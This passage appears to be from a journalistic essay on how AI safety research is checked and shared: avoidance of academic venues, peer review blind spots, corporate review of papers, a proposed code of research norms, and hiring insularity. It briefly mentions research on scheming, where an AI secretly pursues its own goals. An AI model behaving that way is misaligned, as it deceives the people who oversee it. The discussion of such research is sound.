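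But safety researchers outside universities also avoid academic venues for reasons that have little to do with speed. In 2023 Krueger listed the explanations they had given him. Some said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, and some that they didn't know how to write a machine learning paper. The first answer is more worrying, because researchers who listen only to people they have chosen can't know what everyone else would have said.

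Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore academic conferences and so reinvent known methods. Other researchers compared studies of scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts to teach apes language some 50 years ago. They said that most of these studies are written by a small set of authors who already believe in the danger and may read too much into a model's behaviour, as the ape researchers did with their animals. The critics wanted better evidence because they took the risk seriously.

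Peer review would not necessarily have caught these mistakes, since referees often share an author's assumptions. Suppose 30% of a field's results are wrong. Checkers who catch 80% of the wrong results and mistakenly reject 10% of the right ones will accept 6 wrong results for every 63 right ones, so about 9% of what they accept will be wrong. If they share the authors' blind spots and catch only 30% of the errors, that figure rises to 25%. Who does the checking matters more than whether a journal organises it. For example, a philosophy journal sent a paper on functional decision theory to Schwarz, who did not share LessWrong's starting points.

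Companies have made outside checking harder, since outsiders can't examine unpublished results or experiments that were never run. Former OpenAI staff told Transformer that policy, communications and legal employees closely reviewed papers before publication. One said that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, and that people avoided projects they did not expect to get approved. Another said that the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its dangers.

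*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes a code of eight principles that journals, funders and companies could use to score research. The code is meant to make claims about safety easier for other people to check, not to certify that any AI system is safe. One principle calls for independent verification, and another for a structured account of what remains uncertain. A four-level scale of disclosure covers cases where publishing everything would be dangerous or reveal commercial secrets.

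Navaie coded ten alignment papers to see how far current practice falls short. Nine discussed their limitations properly, four reported adversarial or worst-case results, and none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and a sample of ten could miss even a practice followed by a quarter of all alignment papers. The test is also rather unfair, because a paper presenting a new result can't cite replications that come later. A better test would search later papers for replications of both alignment results and ordinary machine learning results, which may be replicated no more often.

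A researcher who followed the code alone would also be at a disadvantage, because a less careful rival may publish first while the researcher waits for an outside team to confirm a result. Navaie recognises this and looks to institutions to change the incentives. A large funder could change them by paying for the checks, and in AI safety a handful of donors could cover most of the non-profit part of the field. But if the same donor paid for both the research and the checking, the checkers would have a reason to be lenient.

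### Exclusion or specialisation

Ordinary specialisation probably explains most of the distance between safety and ethics in conference papers. The two groups need different skills, and they publish largely in the same places. In Silva and Oduro's study, about two-thirds of the ethics papers and 97% of the safety papers appeared at mainstream AI conferences. Referees at the major conferences accepted 1,282 safety papers in 2025, so safety researchers are not avoiding outside scrutiny altogether.

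There is better evidence of exclusion in the older community around the forums, where people need the approval of existing members to be heard. Some of this exclusion comes from convenience. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently hired for a new team, told Transformer that it is much easier to hire someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. If every small organisation hires this way, a capable person without friends in the field will have trouble getting in. Some people inside the community also seem to keep quiet, since critics asked Kemp and his co-author not to name them.

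The community formed its publishing and hiring habits when few academics would listen to it, so outsiders were partly responsible for the exclusion. That is a weaker excuse now that students are eager to study the subject and Saphra calls it a "super, super hot topic", but the community has been slow to change its habits.

None of these studies tracked what happened to a good outside idea. The findings about African American English would be a reasonable place to start, because they concern methods that safety researchers use and appeared at conferences many of them attend. The separate vocabularies did little damage if the people who build safety filters cited the findings and changed the filters. If those people never noticed the findings, the effect on users is much the same whether the cause was exclusion or specialisation.
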